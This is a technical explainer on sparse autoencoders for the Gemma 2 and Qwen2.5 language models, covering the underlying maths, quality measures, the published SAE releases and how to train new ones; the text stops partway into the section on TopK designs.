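# Sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5: training them and editing model behaviour through them

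## What a sparse autoencoder does to a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it holds a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called an activation, for each token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, but many of the SAE's directions are easier. For example, one may be used mainly for text about baseball and another mainly for French. Someone who knows which direction goes with which concept can look for the concept in the model's activations, and can also change the activations to see whether the output changes to match. This requires access to the model's weights, which anyone can download for the Gemma 2 (Google DeepMind) and Qwen2.5 (Alibaba)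 model families.

The simplest way to use an SAE is to run text through the model, see which directions become active, and read the passages where each is strongest. This can also help to debug training data, since a direction that is active on, say, website boilerplate points to the documents that contain it. A direction with a dependable meaning can also serve as a detector for a concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) treat an SAE as a large set of unlabelled detectors, and find labels by comparing the detectors with the tags that Stack Exchange users gave to their own posts. Circuit tracing is more ambitious, and follows how directions at one layer bring about directions at a later one. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) considered full coverage essential for such work, so the large public collection of Gemma 2 SAEs they describe in *Gemma Scope* covers every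 layer of two models. SAEs can also be used for editing, in which someone sets the weight of a direction by hand while the model runs, to make a behaviour more or less likely. Researchers still dispute how well editing works.

### The residual stream

Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes an update of the same length and adds the update on:

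$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{update}$$

The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The number of entries in this vector is the model's hidden size. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) lists a hidden size of 3,584 and 42 layers for Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion parameters. The residual stream at each token therefore receives 84 updates, two from each layer, before the model converts it into scores for the possible next tokens.

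An SAE can also work on other activations. Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs at three places in a layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues point out that a single block typically contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so even a large relative error in copying one block's output is a small error in the stream. A large error in copying the stream itself, however, harms the rest of the computation. The residual stream is also a natural place to edit, since a change there reaches every later layer.

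Information in these models moves only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen illustrate this with two sentences that both open with "The bar", one about closing time and one about metal. At "bar", the model has not yet processed anything that separates the two meanings, so the residual stream at that token is the same in both sentences and no SAE can tell them apart there. The difference can appear only at later tokens.

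### Concepts as directions, and superposition

SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a language model stores a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and that the concept's strength corresponds to how far the activation extends along that direction. An SAE has no single direction for a concept that isn't stored this way. Lieberum and colleagues cite several lines of evidence that a significant fraction of activations consist of sparse sums of meaningful vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen write only that many concepts may lie in linear subspaces, and note that some researchers contest this.

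The directions are hard to find because a concept generally does not have one entry of the vector, or one neuron inside a layer, to itself. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Under the superposition hypothesis, which Jørgensen and Hansen credit to Elhage and colleagues (2022), the concept directions are also densely packed and not fully at right angles to one another.

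For example, a plane can hold three concepts A, B and C with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When A occurs alone at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product with A's direction is 1, and with each of the other two it is −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of all three concepts from only two numbers. The first entry of the activation is a poor guide on its own, because it is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. When A and B occur together, each at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each of their directions is about 0.5, half the correct value.

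So superposition causes little interference between concepts as long as few of them occur at the same time, and the interference shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Two random unit vectors in 3,584 dimensions have a dot product of around 0.017 in size, so the space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. An SAE is meant to separate these directions by giving each one its own hidden unit. It relies on only a few concepts being present on any one token, which is also what makes superposition possible.

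### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its encoder computes a weight for every direction on the list, and its decoder adds up the weighted directions. Lieberum and colleagues write the two steps as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $n$ numbers. For the residual stream, $n$ is the hidden size. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $M$ rows and $n$ columns. Each row belongs to one hidden unit, or latent, so $M$ is the number of latents, also called the SAE's width. Multiplying $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $x$ gives one number per latent, and the encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each number up or down. The function $\sigma$ then sets negative values to zero. In the common JumpReLU and TopK designs, it also sets most of the smaller positive values to zero. The result,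 $f(x)$, is a list of $M$ non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero.

$W_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ rows and $M$ columns. Its column number $i$, written $d_i$, is the decoder direction of latent $i$: the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector that the decoder adds whatever the input. Written out as a sum, the reconstruction is

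$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_M(x)\,d_M$$

with only a few terms that differ from zero. (Jørgensen and Hansen use row vectors for the same equations, so in their notation the decoder directions are rows.) "Small" is a relative word for such a network. With a hidden size of 3,584 and a width of 16,384, the two matrices together hold about 117 million numbers.

In a two-dimensional example, the activation is $x = (1.3, 1.5)$ and a latent has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The latent's encoder row is also (0.6, 0.8), its encoder bias is 0.02, its threshold is 0.5, and the decoder bias is zero. The encoder computes 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.02 = 2. This is above the threshold, so the latent is active at 2, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The reconstruction error is the original minus the reconstruction, (0.1, −0.1),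 and the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. For a different activation, (1, −0.5), the encoder computes 0.22. This is below the threshold, so the latent is zero and the reconstruction is (0, 0).

No setting of this one latent rebuilds (1.3, 1.5) exactly. The best value is 1.98, and it lowers the squared error only to 0.0196, because what remains, (0.112, −0.084), is at right angles to the decoder direction. A second latent with direction (0.8, −0.6), active at 0.14, would supply precisely that remainder. But the training objective puts a price on active latents. For the SAEs of Gemma Scope it is

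$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active latents})$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that the researchers choose. If $\lambda$ is larger than 0.0196, the second latent costs more than it saves, and the solution with the lower loss leaves the remainder out. Some reconstruction error is the price of a short list.

The decoder adds up the latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's value, so changing one latent shifts the reconstruction by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. Raising the latent in the example from 2 to 5 shifts it by 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). The effect on the model's output is less simple because the later layers transform the activation nonlinearly.

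In the example the encoder row and the decoder direction were the same vector, but in general they differ. Suppose that activations can also contain a second concept along (1, 0). The encoder row (0.6, 0.8) would then wrongly add 0.6 to its reading of the first concept for every unit of the second. The row (0, 1.25) avoids this error because its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 1 and its dot product with (1, 0) is 0. It detects the first concept without interference from the second, though it points in a different direction from the first concept. Jørgensen and Hansen point out more generally that a good detector may partly reflect things other than the signal it detects, so they take the decoder directions as the SAE's representation of concepts.

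### Three measures

Three numbers describe how an SAE performs on a body of text. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. Delta loss is the rise in the model's next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, which is called splicing.

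In the two-dimensional example, L0 is 1 for the first activation. If the mean activation were (0.3, 0.5), always predicting the mean would give a squared error of 2 on (1.3, 1.5), and the ratio would be 0.02 / 2 = 0.01. In practice, researchers average both errors over many tokens before dividing. For delta loss, suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.50 when it runs normally and 0.45 when it runs on the reconstruction. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it rises from 0.69 to 0.80, a delta loss of about 0.11.

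FVU counts errors of the same length equally, while delta loss depends on whether the error affects the prediction. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable across their three kinds of site, but delta loss was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream is a bottleneck.

### An overcomplete dictionary

The decoder directions form an overcomplete dictionary, a set with more directions than the activation space has dimensions. The SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B have at least 16,384 latents for a space of 3,584 dimensions, and the widest have 1,048,576, almost 300 for each dimension. The directions are therefore not a basis in the strict sense. A basis of this space has exactly 3,584 vectors, none of which is a combination of the others, and every point has exactly one expression in terms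 of them. With an overcomplete dictionary, the same activation can be decomposed in many ways.

In another two-dimensional example, the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) is twice the third direction. It is also 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, or the third plus 0.6 times the first and 0.8 times the second, and there are infinitely many other mixtures. All of them reproduce the vector exactly, so their reconstruction error is the same. The penalty on active latents favours the first version because it uses one latent, while the others use two or three.

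At full size, the decoder equation for Gemma 2 9B places 3,584 conditions on 16,384 unknown weights. If the weights could be positive or negative, the solutions for a given reconstruction would fill a space of at least 12,800 dimensions. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and mostly zero rules out the great majority of these solutions, but does not guarantee that only one remains. There are about $10^{263}$ ways to pick 100 active latents out of 16,384, and although almost all of them fit a given activation badly, more than one may fit well.

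The trained encoder hides this freedom because one SAE always returns the same weights for the same activation. A second SAE with a different width, or a different penalty on active latents, may split up the activation in another way and reconstruct it about equally well. A list of active latents therefore describes the activation relative to a particular SAE, and experiments are needed to test whether it matches anything the model represents. Earlier papers, and many later ones, use "feature" both for what the SAE has learned and for what the model supposedly represents. Lieberum and colleagues call what the SAE has learned a "latent" to keep the two apart.

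### Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5

Google DeepMind released the 9B and 27B models of Gemma 2 in June 2024 and the 2B model on 31 July, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launches 2B parameter Gemma 2 model* (2024). Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* introduced the 2B model and the Gemma Scope SAEs together. The parameter counts in the model names are rounded. The "2B" model has 2.6 billion parameters, including its embedding table, and some papers call it Gemma 2 2.6B. Alibaba (2024) announced Qwen2.5 on 19 September. Qwen2.5 comes in more sizes, from 0.5B to 72B.

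| Model | Layers | Hidden size |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 4,608 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 896 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 2,048 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5,120 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 5,120 |

The Gemma figures come from the Gemma Team's report. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the figures for Qwen2.5 models up to 7B. The 14B and 32B figures come from the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) and describe its coding models, whose architecture derives directly from Qwen2.5.

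Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B have the same hidden size, so an SAE trained on one would accept activations from the other without an error. Its output would be useless, because the models were trained separately and the same direction need not represent the same thing in both.

Both families include base models, which are only pretrained, and chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. Papers often label the Gemma versions PT ("pre-trained") and IT ("instruction-tuned"), and Alibaba adds "Instruct" to the names of its chat models. For Gemma 2, the further training consisted of fine-tuning on example conversations, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, then averaging the resulting models. Further training changes a model's weights and therefore its activations, so an SAE that fits a base model may not fit the chat model as well.

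Both Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 have been succeeded by newer models. Google DeepMind has since released Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use* describes Gemma 4, the newest generation, in four sizes, up to 31B, and Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, added a fifth in June 2026. Alibaba followed Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026) reported that it had scheduled the open release of a later model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for 26 August 2026. SAEs trained on the older models do not work on these successors. For example, an SAE for Qwen2.5 7B takes 3,584 numbers per token, but Qwen3 8B produces 4,096. Outside researchers cannot train a new SAE for Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, because they would need its weights to record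 its activations. Alibaba kept those weights closed when it launched the model in November 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

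## Published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5

Gemma 2 users can probably use an existing SAE. Gemma Scope covers every layer of the 2B and 9B base models and includes quality measurements. Qwen2.5 has no comparable collection. Individual researchers have released SAEs for some layers of some Qwen2.5 models, mostly without quality figures, so a user has to measure their quality before relying on them and may end up training a new one.

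### Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues number the layers from zero, so layer 20 in the table below is the twenty-first.

| Model | Width | Residual stream | Attention and MLP outputs | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 16,384 | all 26 layers | all layers | 4 billion |
| 2B base | 65,536 | all 26 layers | all layers | 8 billion |
| 2B base | 32,768; 131,072; 262,144; 524,288 | layer 12 | none | 8 billion |
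| 2B base | 1,048,576 | layers 5, 12, 19 | none | 16 billion |
| 9B base | 16,384 | all 42 layers | all layers | 4 billion |
| 9B base | 131,072 | all 42 layers | all layers | 8 billion |
| 9B base | 32,768; 65,536; 262,144; 524,288 | layer 20 | none | 8 billion |
| 9B base | 1,048,576 | layers 9, 20, 31 | none | 16 billion |
| 27B base | 131,072 | layers 10, 22, 34 | none | 8 billion |
| 9B chat | 16,384 | layers 9, 20, 31 | none | 4 billion |
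| 9B chat | 131,072 | layers 9, 20, 31 | none | 8 billion |

Counting each combination of model, layer, site and width once gives 431 SAEs, which fits the "more than 400" that Lieberum and colleagues report for their main release. They trained several SAEs for each combination, with different penalties on active latents, for a total of over 2,000. They also released transcoders for the 2B base model. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, which is useful for circuit tracing.

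The published quality figures are curves of delta loss and FVU against L0, for layers throughout the 2B and 9B models and for the three layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues computed them on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens drawn, like the SAEs' training text, from the mostly English distribution of Gemma 1's pretraining data. They also tested the SAEs on parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Delta loss was lowest on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual dataset, which they conjecture is because the training text is mostly English. The main curves therefore probably understate the error for someone who plans to edit the model's French or Polish.

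Lieberum and colleagues keep the files on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, with one repository for each combination of model and site. Folder names give the layer, width and average L0. For example, the interactive demo on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, uses the 2B base model's SAE from the folder for layer 20, width 16k and average L0 71.

*A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes alternative SAEs with 32,768 latents, including some for Gemma 2 2B. A Matryoshka SAE learns to reconstruct the activation from nested sets of latents, in this case the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192, and then all of them. The aim is to push the most common concepts into the earliest latents. Neuronpedia hosts one of these SAEs, which works on layer 20 and has an L0 of 40 in its name. The SAEs in the paper trained on 750 million tokens of the Pile, less than a tenth of what a Gemma Scope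 SAE of the same width received.

### Releases for Qwen2.5

The best-documented Qwen2.5 release is Arditi's set of SAEs for the residual stream of the 7B chat model, described in *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models*. The SAEs have 131,072 latents each and cover every fourth layer, including layers 11 and 15. Neuronpedia's *Qwen2.5-7B-IT* dates the release to September 2025. The SAEs use the BatchTopK design, which fixes the average number of active latents per token over a batch of text. The release includes several sparsity levels, and the main one averages 64 active latents per token.

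About 70 per cent of the training text came from the Pile, about 30 per cent came from conversations with chatbots, and around 0.5 per cent was deliberately bad medical advice and insecure code. The purpose was to study models that further training had made broadly misaligned. The chat data may well have helped, since in a preliminary comparison on another chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs trained on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer relevant latents than SAEs trained on chat data. The configuration page for Arditi's layer 11 SAE is a poor guide to how the SAE was made, because it lists only the Pile as training data and describes the architecture as "standard".

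These SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width. With 64 active latents per token, the average latent was active about 244,000 times during training, compared with about 3.9 million times for a Gemma Scope SAE at the same sparsity. A latent for a rare concept had far fewer training examples than average.

Chanin's *Qwen2.5 7B IT SAE* offers one SAE for the same chat model, a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents. Its configuration on Neuronpedia lists layer 20, the Pile as training text and 100 active latents per token, but not the number of training tokens or any quality figure. The site's automatic labels also need checking. For example, a language model labelled latent 1902 "technical/medical terms", and nobody has scored that label. The tokens this latent makes more likely are mostly commas, and the ones it makes less likely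 are mostly full stops. It is also active on 7 per cent of tokens, which seems high for medical vocabulary.

HuggingAnalist's *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for four layers of the 1.5B chat model, and *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct*, also by HuggingAnalist, describes SAEs for seven layers of the 0.5B chat model. Both sets use an older design that penalises the sum of the latents' values (an L1 penalty) rather than the number of active latents. The training text is an unusual mixture of mathematics with worked solutions, pairs of better and worse chatbot answers, jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and educational web pages. This mixture may suit work on refusals or reasoning, but it contains little fiction or casual conversation.

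| Release | Model | Residual-stream layers | Width | Training tokens | Published quality figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi | 7B chat | every fourth, including 11 and 15 | 131,072 | 500 million | none on Neuronpedia |
| Chanin | 7B chat | 20 | about 65,000 | not on Neuronpedia | none on Neuronpedia |
| HuggingAnalist | 1.5B chat | 17, 18, 19, 21 | 24,576 | 100 million | none on the model card |
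| HuggingAnalist | 0.5B chat | 16 to 22 | 14,336 | 100 million | none on the model card |

Hugging Face also hosts SAEs by Jiaming Li for the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B chat models, the widest range of sizes from any one person. *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* appears to describe how Li trained them. On the 7B chat model, its method reached a mean squared error of 0.6468, against 5.1985 and 1.5096 for two baseline methods. This is a large improvement, but the error alone is not enough to judge how good the SAE is, because it depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation and every reconstruction would quadruple the error and leave FVU unchanged. Converting the figure into FVU requires the variance of the activations at that layer.

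Other releases serve narrower purposes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* describes rufimelo's TopK SAEs, which have 16,384 latents and cover layers 0, 14 and 27. rufimelo also has a second set with a standard architecture. Both sets were trained on DeltaSecommits, which, judging by its name, contains security-related code changes. The command for loading them refers to "qwen_coder", although the model card names the ordinary chat model. Using the SAEs with the wrong model would not cause an error, so users would need to check which one they fit.

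pozoviy offers SAEs of the same width for layers 5, 15 and 25 of Qwen2.5 7B. Their names end in "lora_merged", which suggests that they belong to a fine-tuned version of the model and may not fit the original. Two releases are for coding models: huypn16, in *sae-Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct-codeforces-8x*, covers several layers between 6 and 22, and adamkarvonen, in *qwen_coder_32b_saes*, provides 20 gigabytes of SAEs for the 32B coding model with a description of only 24 bytes. bew, in *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, has one SAE for the MLP at layer 12 and none for the residual stream. The SAE in 09Catho's *BrainPatch*, for the 1.5B chat model, takes up only about 72 megabytes, which leaves room for about 6,000 latents at 32-bit precision.

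### Base-model SAEs on a chat model

Nearly all the SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on base models, but people often want to edit chat models. Lieberum and colleagues used the 9B model to test whether a base-model SAE also works on the chat model. For comparison, they trained SAEs on the chat model's activations at three layers. The training text was the same kind of pretraining documents used for the base-model SAEs, not real conversations, with each document placed in Gemma's chat format as if a user had sent it.

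Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs on 1,024 responses that the chat model generated from a random sample of the data Google had used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier model. Splicing in a base-model SAE raised the loss on these responses only slightly more than splicing in a chat-model SAE. Measured by FVU, the base-model SAEs still did reasonably well, but the gap was larger.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses concepts it already has, and also adds some chat-specific concepts that matter little for predicting the next token. A base-model SAE would miss the added concepts, which would raise its FVU more than its delta loss. Suppose a chat-model SAE leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, an FVU of 0.20, while a base-model SAE leaves the same 20 per cent plus another 8 per cent from the new concepts, an FVU of 0.28.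 If the later layers hardly use that 8 per cent to predict the next token, delta loss will be about the same for both.

They present this explanation as speculation, and their measurements do not show what the extra error consists of. This matters for editing because a behaviour such as refusing a request could depend on concepts that a base-model SAE misses. Delta loss is averaged over many ordinary tokens, so it could stay low even if the SAE had no usable latent for refusal.

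Delta loss can also mislead when measured on user prompts. When Lieberum and colleagues spliced base-model SAEs into the chat model, the loss on these prompts sometimes fell. They explain that chat training teaches a model to write good responses rather than to predict what users will type, so its predictions of user text are not especially good. Delta loss is therefore better measured on the model's responses.

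There are no chat-model SAEs for Gemma 2 2B to compare with, but the base-model SAEs transferred well to its chat model, as measured by FVU. Rescaling the 9B chat model's activations to the average size of the base model's made the SAEs use fewer latents and very slightly worsened the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

### Suites for newer models

Researchers at Google and Alibaba have since trained large suites of SAEs for the successors of both families. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and one of its case studies uses an SAE to suppress stray Chinese in an English answer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a suite for Qwen3 chat models.

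| Suite | Models | Layers and sites | Width | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | all layers, three sites | 16k and 256k; up to 1 million at four layers per model | 10 and 100; also 50 and 150 at the four layers |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | all layers, residual stream | 32K to 128K | 50 and 100 |
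| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | all layers and three sites for 1.7B and 4B; residual stream at layers 0 to 8 for 8B | 16K and 65K for 1.7B | 80 and 160 for 1.7B |

The suites differ in how they treat chat models. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started each chat-model SAE from the corresponding base-model SAE and trained it further on the chat model's responses to real user prompts. Gemma Scope's chat-model SAEs were not trained on that kind of text. *Qwen-Scope* uses base models, except for Qwen3.5 27B, and trains its SAEs on Alibaba's in-house pretraining data. He and colleagues trained on chat models but used text from educational web pages, and they said only that they would release the weights in "the coming months". They also found that SAE quality depends heavily on the layer. In Qwen3 1.7B, splicing in residual-stream SAEs preserved most of the model's performance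 at the first two layers, markedly less at layers 2 to 4, and gradually more at later layers.

None of these SAEs is useful for Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5. One model might represent French along the direction (1, 0), while another, trained from a different random start, represents it along (0, 1). Both models can work equally well, because each model's later layers have learned to read the directions that its own earlier layers write. But a latent that reads French along (1, 0) would have a value of zero on the second model's French text, and adding its decoder direction to the second model's activations could have any effect. The thresholds are also a problem, because Lieberum and colleagues found that the size of activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. A threshold that suits one place may keep nearly every latent at zero in another, or let far too many activate.

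A base model and its chat model are an exception because the chat model starts from the base model's weights. Most of the base model's directions seem to keep their meaning through the later training, which would explain why the transfer on Gemma 2 works as well as it does.

### Choosing an SAE

The choices below are in the order in which they narrow the options.

1. Site. The residual stream is the usual choice for editing. SAEs for attention or MLP outputs are more useful for finding out which part of a layer produces something. For Qwen2.5, nearly all the published SAEs work on the residual stream anyway.

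2. Layer. Gemma 2 2B and 9B offer every layer, so it is worth trying several. Someone who wants to compare many widths has to use layer 12 of the 2B model or layer 20 of the 9B model. For Qwen2.5 7B, Arditi's SAEs allow a comparison across the depth of the model, while Chanin's is for one layer only.

3. Base or chat. An SAE from the exact model to be edited is the safest choice. For the 9B chat model that means layer 9, 20 or 31. At any other layer, and for the 2B chat model, a base-model SAE is a reasonable substitute, provided that the user measures both FVU and delta loss on the chat model's own responses and checks that the SAE has a latent for the behaviour in question.

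4. Width. Lieberum and colleagues found that wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same L0, but also that a latent in a narrow SAE may split into several more specialised ones in a wider SAE. Memory is a practical limit. At 32-bit precision, an SAE for Gemma 2 9B takes up about 0.5 gigabytes with 16,384 latents, 3.8 gigabytes with 131,072 and 30 gigabytes with 1,048,576. Switching to a 16-bit format halves these figures, and in their tests it made a negligible difference to quality. The narrowest SAE is a sensible place to start.

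5. L0. A lower L0 gives a shorter list of latents to inspect and a larger reconstruction error. The L0 in a Gemma Scope folder name is an average over pretraining text, and it may be different on chat transcripts or code. It makes sense to take two or three of the available levels and compare their delta loss on the text that matters.

6. Licence. Gemma Scope uses the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which permits reuse with attribution, though Gemma 2 itself has a separate custom licence. Gemma Scope 2 also uses CC-BY-4.0, and Qwen gives a custom licence for one of the Qwen-Scope SAEs. HuggingAnalist's two cards for Qwen2.5 state no licence at all, and anyone who wants to redistribute those SAEs or build a product on them should ask for permission first.

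## Training an autoencoder on residual-stream activations

When no suitable SAE has been published, as is usually the case for Qwen2.5, researchers have to train their own. They first run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one layer. They then train the SAE on these activations, leaving the language model unchanged. Several choices in this process can degrade the latents, and some of these mistakes also lower the reconstruction error.

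### Collecting the activations

An SAE can only learn concepts that occur in its training text, so that text should resemble, in content and length, what the model will process when someone edits its behaviour. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for GPT-2 and GPT-4 on 64-token passages, and conceded that these may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. Someone who wants to edit how a model acts late in a long conversation needs long conversations in the training text.

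Lieberum and colleagues discard the activations at beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens, and shuffle the rest in groups of about a million. Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 activations might come from only four documents of a thousand tokens each, and each training step would pull the SAE towards those documents' topics. They suspect that a more thorough shuffle would help little, but did not check.

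The next step is to scale the activations. Lieberum and colleagues divide all the activations at a given layer by one constant $c$, chosen so that the mean squared length of the results is 1. Scaling lets the same settings work at every layer. Without it, if the activations at one layer were ten times as long as at another, the squared errors would be a hundred times as large, and the same penalty coefficient $\lambda$ would have a hundredth of the influence. After training, they multiply the biases and thresholds by $c$ and leave the two matrices unchanged, so that the SAE accepts the model's raw activations.

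A few very large activations can distort this average. Suppose the first activation in every sequence of 1,000 tokens is 100 times as long as each of the others. Its squared length is then 10,000 times theirs and makes up 91 per cent of the sequence's total. Scaling the average to 1 would leave the other 999 activations with a squared length of about 0.09 each, and the squared-error term would mostly reflect one token per sequence.

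The Qwen Team found activations with extreme norms most often in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially at the first token, and removed such outliers before training for *Qwen-Scope*. Discarding special tokens does not remove these outliers if a sequence starts with an ordinary word. HuggingAnalist's model card for the Qwen2.5 1.5B SAEs lists no such filter. Anyone training on Qwen2.5 should therefore plot the norms of a few thousand activations against their position in the sequence, and set a cut-off before computing the scale. It makes sense to skip the excluded tokens when measuring or editing as well, because the SAE will not have been trained on them.

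Storage can be a large expense. At 32-bit precision each number takes 4 bytes, so 8 billion activations from Gemma 2 9B require

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

or about 104 tebibytes (TiB), which Lieberum and colleagues round to 100. This is for one site at one layer. All the sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models came to about 17,000 TiB. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was still typically at least ten times cheaper than running the language model over the text once more, and they reused the same records for many SAEs with different penalties.

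Stored activations must be read from disk fast enough to keep up with training. An SAE with 131,072 latents processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each batch is about 59 megabytes, so the disks had to supply about 1.3 gigabytes per second. At that pace, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours.

Activations are easier to store for a small Qwen2.5 project. Each activation from the 1.5B model has 1,536 numbers, so 100 million tokens take up about 0.56 TiB, which fits on one ordinary drive. Someone who has already chosen all the training settings can also discard each batch after use instead of storing it.

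### ReLU with an L1 penalty

SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. In the formulas below, $z_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$, the number the encoder computes before applying the function $\sigma$, and $f_i$ is the latent's final value.

The oldest of these designs uses the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, and adds the sum of the latents' values (their L1 norm) to the loss:

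$$f_i = \max(z_i, 0) \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty is easy to train with because any small decrease in an active latent reduces it slightly. Its main fault is that it also shrinks latents that are already accurate. Suppose that an activation contains a concept at strength 2, and one latent has exactly the right direction. The loss is $(2 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent settles at 1.8, so the reconstruction is 10 per cent too small even though no other latent is involved.

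Gao and colleagues tested for this shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the activation values that minimised reconstruction error. In ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the encoder's, while SAEs trained without an L1 penalty showed no such bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two kinds of SAE, so shrinkage isn't the only problem with ReLU.

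Noise in the pre-activations is another problem. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a latent whose pre-activation is high when a concept is present, and low but not always negative when it is absent. If the values are 2 and 0.3, ReLU leaves the latent active in both cases. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.5 makes the latent inactive when the concept is absent, but also reduces its activation to 1.5 when the concept is present.

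Training could also shrink the L1 penalty indefinitely without making the SAE any sparser. For example, halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1, or by multiplying each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction in the penalty.

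### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty, because it keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}(z) \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

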